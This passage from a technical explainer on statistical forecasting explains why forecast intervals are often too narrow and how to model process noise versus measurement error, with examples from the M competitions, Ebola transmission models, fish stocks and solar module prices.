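If the errors were normal and centred on the forecasts, those intervals were between 54% and 77% as wide as they needed to be. Missing process noise cannot explain the shortfall, because the models include random shocks and carry them forward. Ignoring parameter uncertainty probably explains only part of it. In a random walk with drift, ignoring the uncertainty in the drift lowers coverage to 87% only when the horizon is about two-thirds as long as the history, and to 71% only when it is 2.4 times as long. Few forecasters look that far ahead. The comparison is rough because exponential smoothing has more parameters than a random walk, but it suggests that much of the shortfall came from using the wrong model or from changes in the series.

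In later work on M3, *Local and Global Trend Bayesian Exponential Smoothing Models* (2023) also found that automatic exponential smoothing and ARIMA, the other standard family of time-series models, gave intervals that were too narrow. Simulating futures from the fitted models made the intervals narrower still. The paper's own method did better on the scaled interval score, but its intervals also tended to be too narrow. For yearly series, nearly 3% of outcomes exceeded its 99th percentile, when only 1% should have.

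The M4 competition published 100,000 series, and its organisers judged forecast intervals by the scaled interval score. They also used the absolute difference between actual and nominal coverage as a supplementary measure, according to *The uncertainty estimation of feature-based forecast combinations* (2019). By the organisers' account, the two most accurate entries also came close to 95% coverage, whereas earlier methods had considerably understated the uncertainty. Both entries had learned from many series at once.

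*Focused Bayesian Prediction* (2019) notes that a standard benchmark, the organisers' own exponential smoothing model with normally distributed errors, came fourth on the interval score. This is consistent with the low coverage found in 2002. A method whose intervals miss the outcome too often can still score well because its point forecasts are accurate and its intervals are moderately wide, and a rank only compares it with the other entries.

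The organisers of the M5 competition, on retail sales, asked for nine percentiles of each outcome instead of one interval, which let them score more of the distribution.

### Why intervals that include shocks are still too narrow

Chatfield gives five possible reasons why intervals are too narrow, some of which may not apply in a given case. The table lists each reason and how it relates to process noise.

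| Chatfield's reason | Connection with process noise |
|---|---|
| The errors are not normal, or the data contain mistakes | The interval includes shocks but may give them the wrong distribution |
| The forecast depends on other variables, which also need forecasting | The interval may leave out shocks to those other variables |
| The forecaster has chosen the wrong model | Sometimes, if the model lets shocks fade when they really accumulate |
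| The parameters are estimates | None |
| The process changes over time | None, unless the change is in the size or persistence of the shocks |

The first reason matters less for 95% intervals than for 99% intervals. Suppose the shocks follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which produces extreme values far more often than the normal distribution, and the forecaster knows their standard deviation. If she assumes a normal distribution, her 95% interval for next year covers almost 96% of outcomes, but her 99% interval misses 2.1% of them instead of 1%. Partly to avoid this problem in the tails, Chatfield recommends publishing 90% or 80% intervals.

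Choosing the wrong model can make intervals much too narrow. In one of Chatfield's examples, two models fitted the same data plausibly, but shocks accumulated in one and faded in the other. The series then rose sharply near the end. Both point forecasts were poor, but the model with accumulating shocks gave much wider intervals, which were more realistic. The difference in width was far larger than parameter uncertainty could have caused.

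With real data it is hard to tell these causes apart, because nobody knows the true process. Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, avoided this by generating 7,200 series from nine processes they defined themselves. They used each method to forecast the next 12 values from 24, 48, 96 or 200 past values. Averaged over the processes, the 80% intervals from standard methods covered less than 80% of outcomes with 24 past values, but at least 80% once there were 96.

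The methods allowed for random shocks whatever the length of the series, so the shortfall in short series must have come mainly from estimating and choosing models with too little data. For instance, one process was seasonal, and exponential smoothing was the right family of models for it, but with only 24 monthly values the automatic procedure never chose a seasonal version.

In these simulations the process also stayed the same during the forecast period. A break in that period makes intervals too narrow, so its absence may be why longer histories fixed low coverage in the simulations but often don't in real series. One of the nine processes had a sudden jump in the past data, which can make intervals too wide. The jump raised the standard methods' estimates of shock size, and their 80% intervals then covered 97% to nearly 100% of outcomes.

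A forecaster who finds low coverage thus can't conclude that she left out process noise. If her model is a deterministic curve, the missing shocks are an obvious possible cause, but the other causes apply to it as well. Measuring how much missing shocks reduce coverage requires a comparison that changes the noise and little else, as in King and colleagues' simulated Ebola outbreaks. But she can widen her intervals without knowing the cause by basing them on past forecast errors, as Gardner proposed in 1988.

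### Forecasting networks trained on many series

Some recent methods do not have the usual bias towards narrow intervals. Time-series *foundation models* are large neural networks that developers train on many series and then apply to new ones without refitting. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them against ARIMA and N-BEATS, an older neural network that needs training on each dataset. In the main test, the models forecast 64 steps ahead. The table gives their calibration errors, which can be compared with the parameter-only model's 0.17.

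| Data | Time step | Five foundation models | N-BEATS | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online reviews | Hour | 0.012–0.015 | 0.061 | 0.176 |
| Shop sales, from M5 | Day | 0.031–0.052 | 0.108 | 0.131 |
| Blood glucose | 5 minutes | 0.031–0.050 | 0.092 | 0.141 |
| Heart rate | Second | 0.048–0.077 | 0.121 | 0.204 |
| Crime reports | Day | 0.014–0.035 | 0.103 | 0.168 |
| Patent filings | Month | 0.154–0.259 | 0.242 | 0.247 |

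On the first five datasets, the foundation models were much better calibrated, and their intervals were not consistently too narrow or too wide. Adler and colleagues suggest this is because developers train the models directly on how well their percentiles match outcomes. The baselines' intervals were too wide, which also goes against the usual pattern. On the review data, ARIMA's intervals contained 35 percentage points more outcomes than they should have, averaged over nominal levels from 20% to 80%.

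ARIMA may have been an unusually weak baseline in the 2025 study. On a simulated series of pure noise, for which it can in principle give perfect intervals, its intervals were about twice as wide as the data's actual spread. Ebrahim and El-Kotory used the same software package, and their 80% ARIMA intervals covered 79.4% of outcomes on average, so the excess width probably comes more from the test setup than from ARIMA itself. The foundation models' small errors are still impressive because they don't depend on the comparison with ARIMA.

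The glucose data also show why a forecaster shouldn't rely on a combined score alone. ARIMA had the worst calibration error of the seven methods but ranked first on a score that, like the interval score, rewards accuracy and narrowness as well as calibration.

Every method's intervals were too narrow on the patent data, the exception to the good results. The test period ran from 2004 to 2014, or 132 months, enough for only two non-overlapping 64-month forecasts per series. The 83 series also covered the same years, so this is closer to one bad episode than to 83 separate failures. The good results also rest on fewer separate tests than the number of forecasts suggests. The 1,800 heart-rate forecasts come from six people and contain only about 30 non-overlapping stretches of 64 seconds. The study tested no percentile beyond the 10th and 90th, so its results provide little evidence about 95%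 intervals.

Results from 2026 are more mixed. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* tested 14 networks on 55 datasets. Most had calibration errors between 0.08 and 0.10 when it measured each horizon separately. The worst was Sundial, whose 80% intervals covered 40% of outcomes. Michael and colleagues found similar coverage for Sundial, about 35%, on the Polish electricity grid. The developers of the network in *t₀* found its intervals too narrow by only about two percentage points.

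Ebrahim and El-Kotory tested TimesFM-3, which Google released in August 2026. Its 80% intervals covered 80% to 83% of outcomes at every series length. On average, this was closer to the nominal 80% than the coverage of any standard method in their main comparison. But its coverage ranged from 58% to 92% across individual combinations of process and length. No method gave reliable intervals for all nine processes.

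The intervals of several neural networks cover fewer outcomes as the horizon lengthens. *ISOMORPH* (2026) tested three networks on demand in a simulated supply chain. The 80% intervals of two covered between 76% and 84% of outcomes, while coverage for the third, Chronos, fell from 69.5% to 63.0% as the horizon grew. In the Romanian traffic data, two networks that were almost perfectly calibrated ten seconds ahead covered only 7% and 24% of outcomes at 1,800 seconds. Those figures are very imprecise because they come from two test periods at one junction, but two other networks stayed within six percentage points of nominal coverage on the same data.

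Part of this decline comes from forecasting in blocks, which many networks do because they can forecast only a limited number of steps at once. In the simplest version, the software adds the median forecast for the first block to the past data, as if those values had been observed, and then forecasts the next block. Each block's intervals therefore leave out the uncertainty from earlier blocks. For a random walk with known drift and blocks of 64 steps, a 95% interval made this way would cover 19% of outcomes at step 65. At step 256 it would be half as wide as it should be and cover 67%.

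Adler and colleagues compared two remedies on forecasts of 256 steps. One carries forward a separate forecast for each percentile. The other draws a random value at each step, carries it forward, and repeats the process 100 times, so that each simulated future keeps its own shocks. For blocks of the same length, the random draws gave better calibration, but both remedies left the intervals too narrow, especially with short blocks. Two networks that can forecast all 256 steps without feeding earlier forecasts back in tended to be better calibrated than either remedy.

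## Deciding whether the process itself is random

To check whether missing process noise explains low coverage, a forecaster has to look at the order of her past errors as well as their size. A plot of the errors over time takes minutes and can often rule out pure measurement error. Hindcasts, a formal test and simulation can provide more evidence, but if the series is short, even all of these together may not settle the question.

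### Plotting the gaps around the curve

The *residuals* are the gaps between the data and the fitted curve. If they are only measurement errors, they fall above and below the curve in no particular order, but if shocks to the process accumulate, they stay on one side for years at a time.

The forecaster can check for runs of high or low residuals by computing the correlation between each residual and the next. If 25 residuals are independent, this correlation falls within about 0.4 of zero 95% of the time. For residuals from a trend line fitted to 25 years of a random walk, it averages a little over 0.5. A high correlation is good evidence against pure measurement error, but it doesn't prove that shocks are permanent. Shocks that take several years to fade and fitted curves of the wrong shape also produce such runs.

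Mattamira and Prosper Feldman (2025), in *Stochasticity and Practical Identifiability in Epidemic Models*, simulated epidemics in which every infection and recovery occurred at random. They compared each epidemic with the deterministic curve for the same parameters. The residuals were strongly correlated from day to day, and the correlation faded slowly. When they instead added independent noise to the curve, they found no correlation.

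### What yearly changes reveal

Process noise and observation noise also leave different traces in the changes from one record to the next. When a survey misses a tenth of the fish, the recorded change is about 10% too low that year and 10% too high the next, but no rebound follows a cold spring that kills a tenth of them. On the log scale:

- recorded change = drift + this year's shock + this year's measurement error − last year's measurement error

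Each measurement error enters two neighbouring changes with opposite signs. If σ is the standard deviation of the shocks and s that of the measurement errors, then

**correlation between neighbouring changes = −s²/(σ² + 2s²)**

The correlation between successive changes is zero for a random walk measured perfectly and −0.5 for pure measurement error around a trend. *Bollinger Bands Thirty Years Later* (2012), on a method of charting share prices, gives the same two limits for a random walk recorded with noise.

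The forecaster can use the covariance between neighbouring changes to estimate both kinds of noise. Suppose the recorded changes have a variance of 0.015 and this covariance is −0.0025. The measurement errors then have a variance of 0.0025, and the shocks have the remaining 0.015 − 2 × 0.0025 = 0.010. If she treated all the variation as process noise, she would estimate σ as 0.122 instead of 0.10 and make her long-range intervals about 22% too wide.

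The correlation in this example is only −0.17, and an estimate from 25 changes has a standard error of about 0.2, so she couldn't distinguish it from zero. Real shocks that fade also make the correlation negative. *Population assessment using multivariate time‐series analysis*, a study of rockfish in Puget Sound, warns that the two kinds of noise can be hard to separate in a single series. A second survey in the same year would help, because any difference between the two counts must be measurement error.

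*Population dynamics of foxes during restricted-area culling in Britain* reports a failed attempt to estimate the process noise from culling records, which contained too little information about it. The researchers instead fixed its standard deviation at 0.2, based on fox ecology and earlier studies, and checked how much this choice affected their results.

### Comparing hindcasts from the two models

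Hindcasts can show whether the trend line or the latest value is the better starting point for a forecast. In the running example, one year ahead, the trend line's errors are about twice as large as the random walk's if shocks accumulate. If the stock returns to a trend instead, the random walk's errors are about a third larger than the trend line's. Errors also grow much faster with the horizon when shocks accumulate, so their growth can help distinguish the two cases.

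A single short series allows few separate hindcasts. A forecaster can pool many series if she assumes they follow the same kind of process, as Farmer and Lafond did with 53 technologies. Many of their series had only 15 or 20 yearly costs, but together they provided 6,391 hindcasts up to 20 years ahead. Random-walk forecasts were more accurate on average than trend lines, especially at short horizons, and their errors grew with the horizon roughly as expected if shocks accumulate.

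Farmer and Lafond then created artificial cost histories for every technology and forecast them in the same way. When they made the shocks independent, the squared errors were about half as large as in the real data. When they made neighbouring changes positively correlated, the errors matched. Measurement error would have made that correlation negative, but record-keeping might explain part of it, because many of the records are yearly averages, and averaging a random walk creates positive correlation between its changes.

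### Why a unit-root test rarely settles the question

A *unit-root test* tests whether shocks persist. The usual version, the Dickey–Fuller test, estimates ρ, the fraction of a deviation that remains one time step later. The forecaster starts by assuming that ρ equals one, as in a random walk, and rejects this only if the estimate is far enough below one. The test's *power* is the chance that she rejects the random walk when shocks fade.

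A unit root test often fails to detect that shocks fade when the series is short. Arltová and Fedorová simulated 3,000 series for each of 99 values of ρ between 0.01 and 0.99 in *Selection of Unit Root Test* (2016). With 25 data points, the test detected the fading about 70% of the time at best, even when ρ was near 0 and shocks almost vanished within one step. When ρ exceeded 0.3, it missed the fading more than half the time. With 100 data points, it almost always detected the fading for ρ up to 0.6.

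*High-Dimensional Forecasting in the Presence of Unit Roots and Cointegration* (2019) notes that tests are considerably less powerful when they allow for a trend. A fitted trend line follows part of a random walk's wandering, so the remaining deviations seem to fade. In a 25-year random walk, the estimate of ρ averages about 0.6 instead of the true value of 1. To keep false alarms rare, the forecaster can reject the random walk only if the estimate is below about 0.3. If the true ρ is 0.8, the estimate falls that low roughly one time in ten. Leaving the trend out of the test doesn't help, because the false-alarm rate is then wrong if the data do contain a trend.

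With 15 to 30 data points, failing to reject the random walk is very weak evidence for it. Arltová and Fedorová suggest adding the KPSS test, which starts from the opposite assumption, that shocks fade. If neither test rejects its starting assumption, the forecaster knows only that her data are compatible with both.

The test can still help her choose a point forecast. Diebold and Kilian (1999), in *Unit Root Tests are Useful for Selecting Forecasting Models*, compared three strategies on simulated series: always using a random walk, always using an estimated trend model in which shocks can fade, and letting the test choose. In almost every case, letting the test choose was at least as accurate as always using the random walk. In short series the test usually kept the random walk. This often gave better forecasts even when shocks did fade slowly, because trend models estimated from little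 data were biased and occasionally produced absurd forecasts. But they measured the accuracy of point forecasts, and a model that gives a good point forecast can still give an interval of the wrong width.

### Simulating the fitted model

A more general check is to simulate many series from the fitted model and compare them with the real one. The forecaster picks a statistic, such as the growth rate or the correlation between neighbouring values, and computes it for the data and for every simulation. If the real value lies beyond nearly all the simulated ones, the model is missing something. For example, a deterministic curve with independent measurement noise almost never produces long runs of residuals with the same sign, so such runs in the data are evidence against that model.

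King and colleagues applied this check to weekly Ebola cases in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone up to the end of September 2014. They fitted a model with random transmission to each country's counts and simulated 500 outbreaks from each fitted model. The overall trends looked right, but in Guinea and Liberia the real counts were more strongly correlated from one week to the next than in almost any simulation. The simulated outbreaks fluctuated too much from week to week, possibly because the model treats each country as one evenly mixed population, while the real outbreak flared up in scattered local hotspots. A model can therefore include random shocks and still have the wrong kind of randomness. The Sierra Leone model passed the correlation check but looked less convincing on a wider set of statistics.

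The result can depend on the exact statistic used. *Case Study* (King, Ionides and He, 2026), a teaching lesson based on the Ebola paper, repeats the check for Guinea with the logarithms of the counts. The week-to-week correlation was 0.76 in the data and averaged 0.61 in the simulations. About 8% of the simulations had a higher correlation than the data, which is weak evidence against the model.

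### What the Ebola simulations tested

King and colleagues also tested how well deterministic models estimate the *basic reproduction number*, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. They simulated 500 outbreaks of 39 weeks at each of three levels of measurement noise, all with random transmission and a true reproduction number of 1.4. They fitted a deterministic model to each outbreak's weekly counts and, separately, to its cumulative counts. With cumulative counts, nominal 99% confidence intervals contained the true reproduction number only about 25% of the time.

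This figure is the coverage of a parameter, and forecast coverage could be quite different. It also doesn't measure the effect of leaving out process noise, because every fit in the experiment used a deterministic model. With weekly counts, the same model gave wider intervals and recovered the true amount of measurement noise. The estimates of the reproduction number were about right on average with either kind of data. King and colleagues graph the coverage for weekly counts but don't give the number in the text.

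They give three reasons why deterministic models fitted to cumulative counts are overconfident:

- Each total includes all earlier measurement errors, so successive errors are not independent, as the fitting method assumes.
- The cumulative curve is smooth, so the fit underestimates the measurement noise.
- The model has no random transmission, so the uncertainty in its forecasts grows too slowly with the horizon.

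The first two problems come from using cumulative data, and only the third comes from leaving out process noise. A running sum of independent weekly errors is a random walk, so fitting a model to cumulative data is like fitting a trend line to a random walk, even if the epidemic is deterministic. If the weekly errors have equal variance, the errors in the totals for weeks 38 and 39 have a correlation of about 0.99.

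According to *Spatiotemporal Evolution of Ebola Virus Disease at Sub-National Level*, most published transmission models of the Ebola epidemic relied on cumulative national counts, especially early on. A review, *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, compared 16 published intervals for the reproduction number. The median interval was about 85% narrower when modellers used cumulative counts, although the comparison covers only eight publications.

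The two Sierra Leone forecasts described earlier differed in both model and data, because King and colleagues fitted the stochastic model to weekly counts. To separate the effects, they fitted both models to both kinds of data in the appendices to the preprint, *Avoidable errors in the modeling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens* (2014). The table gives the 95% confidence intervals for the reproduction number.

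| Model and data | Guinea | Liberia | Sierra Leone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, cumulative counts | 1.2–1.24 | 1.9–2.1 | 1.25–1.31 |
| Stochastic, cumulative counts | 1.2–1.3 | 1.9–2.1 | 1.2–1.3 |
| Deterministic, weekly counts | 1.2–1.3 | 1.7–2.2 | 1.3–1.4 |
| Stochastic, weekly counts | 1.1–1.3 | 1.7–2.2 | 1.2–1.4 |

In Liberia, changing from cumulative to weekly counts increases the interval's width from 0.2 to 0.5, while changing the model makes no visible difference. The differences in the other two countries are small, and rounding partly hides them. A forecast needs to include process noise in any case, because transmission remains random after the data end.

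Leaving process noise out of the model can also make parameter intervals unreliable in smaller outbreaks. Mattamira and Prosper Feldman fitted a deterministic model to the number of people currently infected in a simulated population of 1,000, rather than to cumulative cases. They built nominal 68% confidence regions for the transmission and recovery rates by assuming independent noise of 10%. Across 16 types of epidemic, these regions contained the true rates 0% to 28% of the time, compared with 63% to 77% for regions based on random transmission.

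Part of that gap may arise because they fixed the noise at 10%, whereas King and colleagues estimated its size from the data. But coverage was at most 5% even when Mattamira and Prosper Feldman drew independent noise from the actual residuals of simulated epidemics. Those draws had realistic sizes but lacked the residuals' correlation from day to day.

Chance also matters more at the start of an epidemic, because few people are infected. Taylor, Dushoff and Weitz (2016), in *Stochasticity and the limits to confidence when estimating R0 of Ebola*, simulated Ebola-like outbreaks and tracked each for about six weeks after its 50th case. They then identified the reproduction numbers that could plausibly produce a given growth rate. For an estimate of 2.10, random transmission alone gave a range of 1.80 to 2.45. By comparison, one of the first published intervals for Guinea ran from 1.50 to 1.52.

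### When the data cannot decide

Suppose that after all these checks, a forecaster with 25 years of fish counts still can't tell whether shocks accumulate. The yearly changes and the residuals around the trend line both have a standard deviation of 0.10 on the log scale. The stock is on the trend line today, so the trend model and the random walk both forecast a median of 259 in ten years. One year ahead, their intervals are almost equally wide, so the choice of model hardly matters. Ten years ahead, the random walk's interval is three times as wide as the trend model's on the log scale.

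She can simulate futures from both models and combine them in one ensemble, with each model's share equal to the probability she gives it. The table compares the ensemble's 95% interval with each model's own. The scores are average interval scores on the log scale, where lower is better.

| Interval used | Range in ten years | Coverage if shocks accumulate | Score if shocks accumulate | Score if shocks last one year |
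|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend line | 205–328 | 47% | 5.3 | 0.6 |
| Random walk | 125–540 | 95% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Half of each | 140–480 | 90% | 1.9 | 1.2 |

If she wrongly chooses the trend line, more than half of the outcomes fall outside her interval. Wrongly choosing the random walk covers nearly every outcome, but with an interval three times as wide as necessary, which does harm if it delays action. By these scores, she should prefer the trend line's interval only if she is at least 80% sure that shocks fade. She can instead combine the models, but even a small probability that shocks accumulate makes the interval much wider. With a 20% share for the random walk, the combined interval runs from 169 to 399, nearly twice as wide on the log scale as the trend line's.

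Unneeded process noise also makes estimates less precise. *Robust Parameter Estimation in Dynamical Systems by Stochastic Differential Equations* (2025) fitted deterministic and stochastic models to 1,000 simulated deterministic epidemics. Neither model's estimates seemed biased, but the stochastic model's varied more. Diebold and Kilian found that wrongly assuming a random walk in a long series roughly doubles the mean squared error of point forecasts far ahead, because the forecast includes the latest deviation from the trend, which has faded by the date being forecast.

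The weights can come from hindcast scores, from how well each model fits the data, or from knowledge of the process. King, Ionides and He used the fit to weight 50 sets of parameter values in a forecast for Sierra Leone, and the result was equivalent to giving equal weight to only about six of them. A forecaster could weight noise models the same way, but in a short series one or two unusual years can determine which model fits better. Knowledge of the process may be more reliable. If next year's fish are the offspring of this year's survivors, a bad year probably has lasting effects, so the forecaster has reason to give the random walk substantial weight even if the trend line fits slightly better.

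## Adding process noise to a forecast

After choosing a noise model, or several weighted models, a forecaster can simulate futures and read the intervals from them. For a plain random walk with drift, the formula gives the same answer, but simulation also works when shocks are correlated, when the growth rate changes over time, or when an epidemic model has no formula.

### The simulation step by step

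1. Choose a scale on which shocks are about the same size whatever the level. For a quantity that grows by percentages, this is the logarithm. For a share between 0 and 100%, the logarithm of the odds keeps every simulated value within those limits.
2. Compute the past changes on this scale. Their average estimates the drift, and their standard deviation estimates the shock size.
3. Begin a run by drawing a shock size and a drift that are plausible given the data. Keep both for the whole run.
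4. At each time step, draw a new shock and add it, together with the drift, to the previous value.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 thousands of times.
6. At each horizon, sort the simulated values and convert them back to the original units. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the limits of the 95% interval.

For step 3, suppose she has T past changes. She draws a number from the chi-squared distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom, then multiplies her estimated shock variance by T − 1 and divides by that number. The square root of the result is the shock size for this run. She then draws the drift from a normal distribution around her estimate, with a standard deviation equal to this shock size divided by √T. Snyder and colleagues simulate a wider family of time-series models in the same order, drawing the shock size first, then the other parameters, then future shocks.

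One run of the fish example might start with a shock size of 0.11 and a drift of 0.08. If the first three shocks are −0.05, 0.12 and 0.02, the log of the stock rises by 0.03, 0.20 and 0.10, and the stock goes from 100 to 103, 126 and 139. With 10,000 runs, about 250 values lie beyond each limit of the 95% interval. With 100 runs, only two or three do, so the limits change noticeably from one simulation to the next.

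A correct simulation draws a new shock every year but a new drift only once per run, and it is easy to mix these up. If she draws one shock per run and reuses it every year, the shocks never cancel, and they contribute 1.0 to the standard deviation after ten years instead of 0.32. If she draws a new drift every year, her errors about the drift mostly cancel, although a real mistake about the growth rate would persist. The drift then contributes 0.004 to the ten-year variance instead of 0.04.

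### Leaving out either draw

The table shows 95% intervals for the fish stock, with the shock size fixed at 0.10 so that only the other two draws differ.

| Years ahead | Drift and shocks drawn | Drift drawn, no shocks | Shocks drawn, drift fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90–134 | 106–114 | 90–134 |
| 10 | 125–540 | 175–384 | 140–482 |
| 25 | 271–4,332 | 407–2,887 | 407–2,887 |

The two incomplete simulations give the same interval at 25 years, but their simulated paths differ greatly. Without shocks, the stock rises every year in nearly every run, whereas with shocks and a fixed drift it falls in at least one of the 25 years in about 99% of runs.

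Drawing the parameters at random, instead of treating their estimates as exact, matters most when the series is short. Snyder and colleagues compared the two methods on seasonal quarterly series generated from a known process. With 16 past values, the intervals that treated the estimates as exact reached 68% of their nominal coverage on average, and those simulated with randomly drawn parameters reached 89%. With 72 values, the figures were 92% and 95%.

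### Estimating process noise and observation noise together

Step 2 counts every recorded change as a real change in the stock. If the records contain measurement error, the forecaster can fit the state-space model described at the start, in which one equation describes how the true stock changes over time and another adds the survey error. She can't observe the true stock, so she has to estimate it along with the sizes of the process noise and the survey error.

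The standard method is the *Kalman filter*, which works through the record one year at a time. It forecasts this year's stock from last year's estimate, compares the forecast with the new survey count, and moves the estimate part of the way towards the count. On the log scale, the fraction of the way is

**forecast variance / (forecast variance + measurement variance)**

Suppose the shocks have a standard deviation of 0.10 and the measurement errors 0.05. After a few years, the fraction of the gap between forecast and survey count by which the filter moves the estimate settles at 83%. If the forecast is 110 fish and the survey counts 99, the new estimate is about 101. With measurement errors of 0.20, the fraction would be 39% and the estimate about 106, because a low count would more often result from measurement error. Snyder and colleagues point out that once the fraction settles, the filter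 is the same as exponential smoothing.

To find the two noise levels, the forecaster tries different pairs of values. For each pair, the filter gives a forecast and a variance for every past count, and she uses these to compute how probable the actual counts were. She can keep the pair that makes the actual counts most probable or, better, draw a different plausible pair for each run. If the series is short, the range of plausible pairs will usually be wide.

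Each simulation run then starts from a random draw of the current stock, which in the example has a standard deviation of about 0.046 around the estimate of 101. If the forecaster wants an interval for a future survey count instead of the stock itself, she also adds a random measurement error to the final value of each run.

### How well the method worked for 53 technologies

The largest test of this approach on technology costs is Farmer and Lafond's set of 6,391 hindcasts. Each forecast used five past changes, so h + h²/T rises from 1.2 at one year to 100 at 20 years. The squared errors grew at about that rate, but they were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce.

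To close the gap, they let part of each shock repeat the following year:

**change in log cost = drift + new shock + θ × previous year's shock**

With θ = 0.63, a shock eventually moves the cost by 1.63 times its first-year effect. If the yearly changes have the same variance as before, the variance of the forecast error many years ahead is about 1.9 times as large, nearly the missing factor of two. To simulate this, the forecaster only has to store each shock for one more step.

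Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 because it made the simulated errors match the observed ones, so the match is not an independent test of the model. Still, a single value fit 20 horizons at once, which they note was far from guaranteed, and the pooled errors had about the right distribution. When they estimated θ directly from the cost series, they got 0.25, which failed the same distribution check. A forecaster without thousands of past errors to tune against would have had only this lower estimate. Using it reduces coverage moderately. If 0.63 is right, 95% intervals built with 0.25 cover about 92% of outcomes far ahead, compared with about 84% for intervals built with independent shocks.

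The yearly averaging in many of the records would by itself produce a θ of about 0.27, which could explain the value found in the series. The rest may come from changes in the rate of progress, which affect the hindcast errors but are not included in the model.

The choice of technologies may also make the errors look smaller than a real forecaster's would be. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the whole record, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster partway through the record could not have known which ones to drop. Even for the remaining 53, costs more than 11 years ahead tended to be somewhat higher than forecast.

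### Solar modules from 2013 to 2024

Farmer and Lafond applied the method to solar modules (the panels without installation). The price in 2013 was $0.82 per watt. The previous 33 yearly changes gave a drift of −0.10 and a shock size of 0.15 on the log scale. Eleven years of that drift multiply the price by e^(−1.1), or 0.333, so the median forecast for 2024 is $0.27 in 2013 dollars.

The uncertainty in the drift contributes a standard deviation of 11 × 0.15/√33 = 0.29. Independent shocks raise the total to 0.15 × √(11 + 11²/33) = 0.57. For correlated shocks, the expression under the root becomes

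**[(1 + 2θ(T − 1)/T + θ²)(h + h²/T) − 2θ] / (1 + θ²)**

which is 26.6 for θ = 0.63, and the standard deviation is 0.77. The last column gives the chance that modules cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

| What the forecast includes | Standard deviation, 2024 | 95% interval, 2024 | Chance of a higher price in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift uncertainty only | 0.29 | $0.16–$0.48 | About 1 in 16,000 |
| Plus independent shocks | 0.57 | $0.09–$0.84 | 1.3% |
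| Plus correlated shocks | 0.77 | $0.06–$1.24 | 5% |

The widest interval uses a θ of 0.63, pooled from other technologies. Solar's own record gave a θ of only 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.17, so it does not support 0.63. Farmer and Lafond used the pooled value because they considered estimates from single short series unreliable.

Checking the forecast requires a 2024 price, and published prices differ by a factor of three. *Winter 2025 Solar Industry Update* (Feldman, Zuboy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the global spot price fell by 22% during 2024, to $0.09 per watt in December, while the average US price in the third quarter was $0.29. pv magazine's *Module price madness* (2024) puts the mainstream price in January at nearly $0.15. US prices overall rose by about a third between 2013 and 2024, so the table divides each price by 1.33.

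| 2024 price | In 2013 dollars | Drift uncertainty only | Plus independent shocks | Plus correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global spot, December | $0.07 | Below | Below | Inside |
| Mainstream, January | $0.11 | Below | Inside | Inside |
| US average, third quarter | $0.22 | Inside | Inside | Inside |

The forecast used a price series from market-research firms, and none of these prices continues it exactly. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) extends the series with a benchmark for modules sold in Europe. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) gives a typical module cost for 2023 of $260 per kilowatt in 2020 dollars. That is about $0.23 per watt in 2013 dollars, well inside all three intervals for that year.

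The December price was also unusual. According to *Trends 2025* (IEA PVPS, 2025), a report from the International Energy Agency's solar research programme, extreme overcapacity from 2023 on pushed prices to unsustainably low levels. pv magazine describes a November price of $0.087 as below the cost of production. At least part of that fall could reverse. The US price, by contrast, is unusually high because trade barriers keep many cheap imports out.

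If the December spot price is the right comparison, it is strong evidence against the parameter-only interval, under which a price that low has a chance of less than one in 10,000. It doesn't settle whether the shocks are correlated or independent, because the December price is about three times as likely with correlated shocks, while the US price is slightly more likely with independent ones. A single outcome is also almost no evidence about coverage.

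### A growth rate that wanders

So far, the drift has stayed constant within each run. But a fishery's growth rate can change as the sea warms, and a technology's rate of progress can change as engineers exhaust one approach and find another. The simplest way to model this is to make the drift a random walk too, by adding a small random change to it each year before adding the drift to the level.

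A change in the drift affects every later year. If it occurs in the first year of a ten-year forecast, it enters the total ten times, and if it occurs in the second year, nine times. When the yearly changes in the drift have standard deviation ω, their contribution to the error variance is

**ω²(1² + 2² + … + h²) ≈ ω²h³/3**

Suppose the fish stock's growth rate typically changes by one percentage point a year, so that ω = 0.01. To isolate the effect, we assume in the table that the forecaster knows today's drift exactly.

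| Years ahead | Variance from shocks | Variance from wandering drift | 95% interval, fixed drift | 95% interval, wandering drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 90–134 | 90–134 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 140–482 | 125–538 |
| 25 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 407–2,887 | 187–6,271 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 4.29 | 2,936–46,940 | 161–857,000 |

The wandering hardly matters for the first few years, but its effect exceeds that of the ordinary shocks after about 17 years and then dominates. It is barely detectable in 25 years of data, because it would typically make the average growth rates of the two halves differ by about three percentage points, while ordinary shocks would make them differ by about four.

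Some standard business software already includes a wandering drift. Snyder and colleagues tested the Holt–Winters method, which forecasts a level, a growth rate and a seasonal pattern. In two of their three settings, a tenth of each shock goes into the growth rate permanently. With shocks of 0.10, the growth rate wanders as much as the drift in the table.

Farmer and Lafond forecast technology costs up to 20 years ahead and found no strong sign that errors grew faster than their formula predicts. Their forecasts also improved as they lengthened the history from 4 changes to 16. If drifts had wandered quickly, the older data would have been out of date and might have made the forecasts worse.

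A forecaster who expects growth rates to change but not to move away permanently can model them as returning to an average. If the growth rate keeps 80% of its deviation from that average each year, a change of 0.01 eventually moves the level by a total of 0.05. These changes in the growth rate then add at most 0.0025 a year to the variance, a quarter of what the ordinary shocks add, and the 50-year interval stays close to the one for a fixed drift.

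### An epidemic with a changing transmission rate

How fast an epidemic grows depends on people's behaviour, control measures and much else that nobody can measure in time. *Real-time forecasting of infectious disease dynamics with a stochastic semi-mechanistic model* (Funk, Camacho and colleagues, 2018) combines these influences into one transmission rate whose logarithm follows a random walk. The rest of the model moves people through the stages of infection in the usual way, and a separate observation equation allows for unreported cases.

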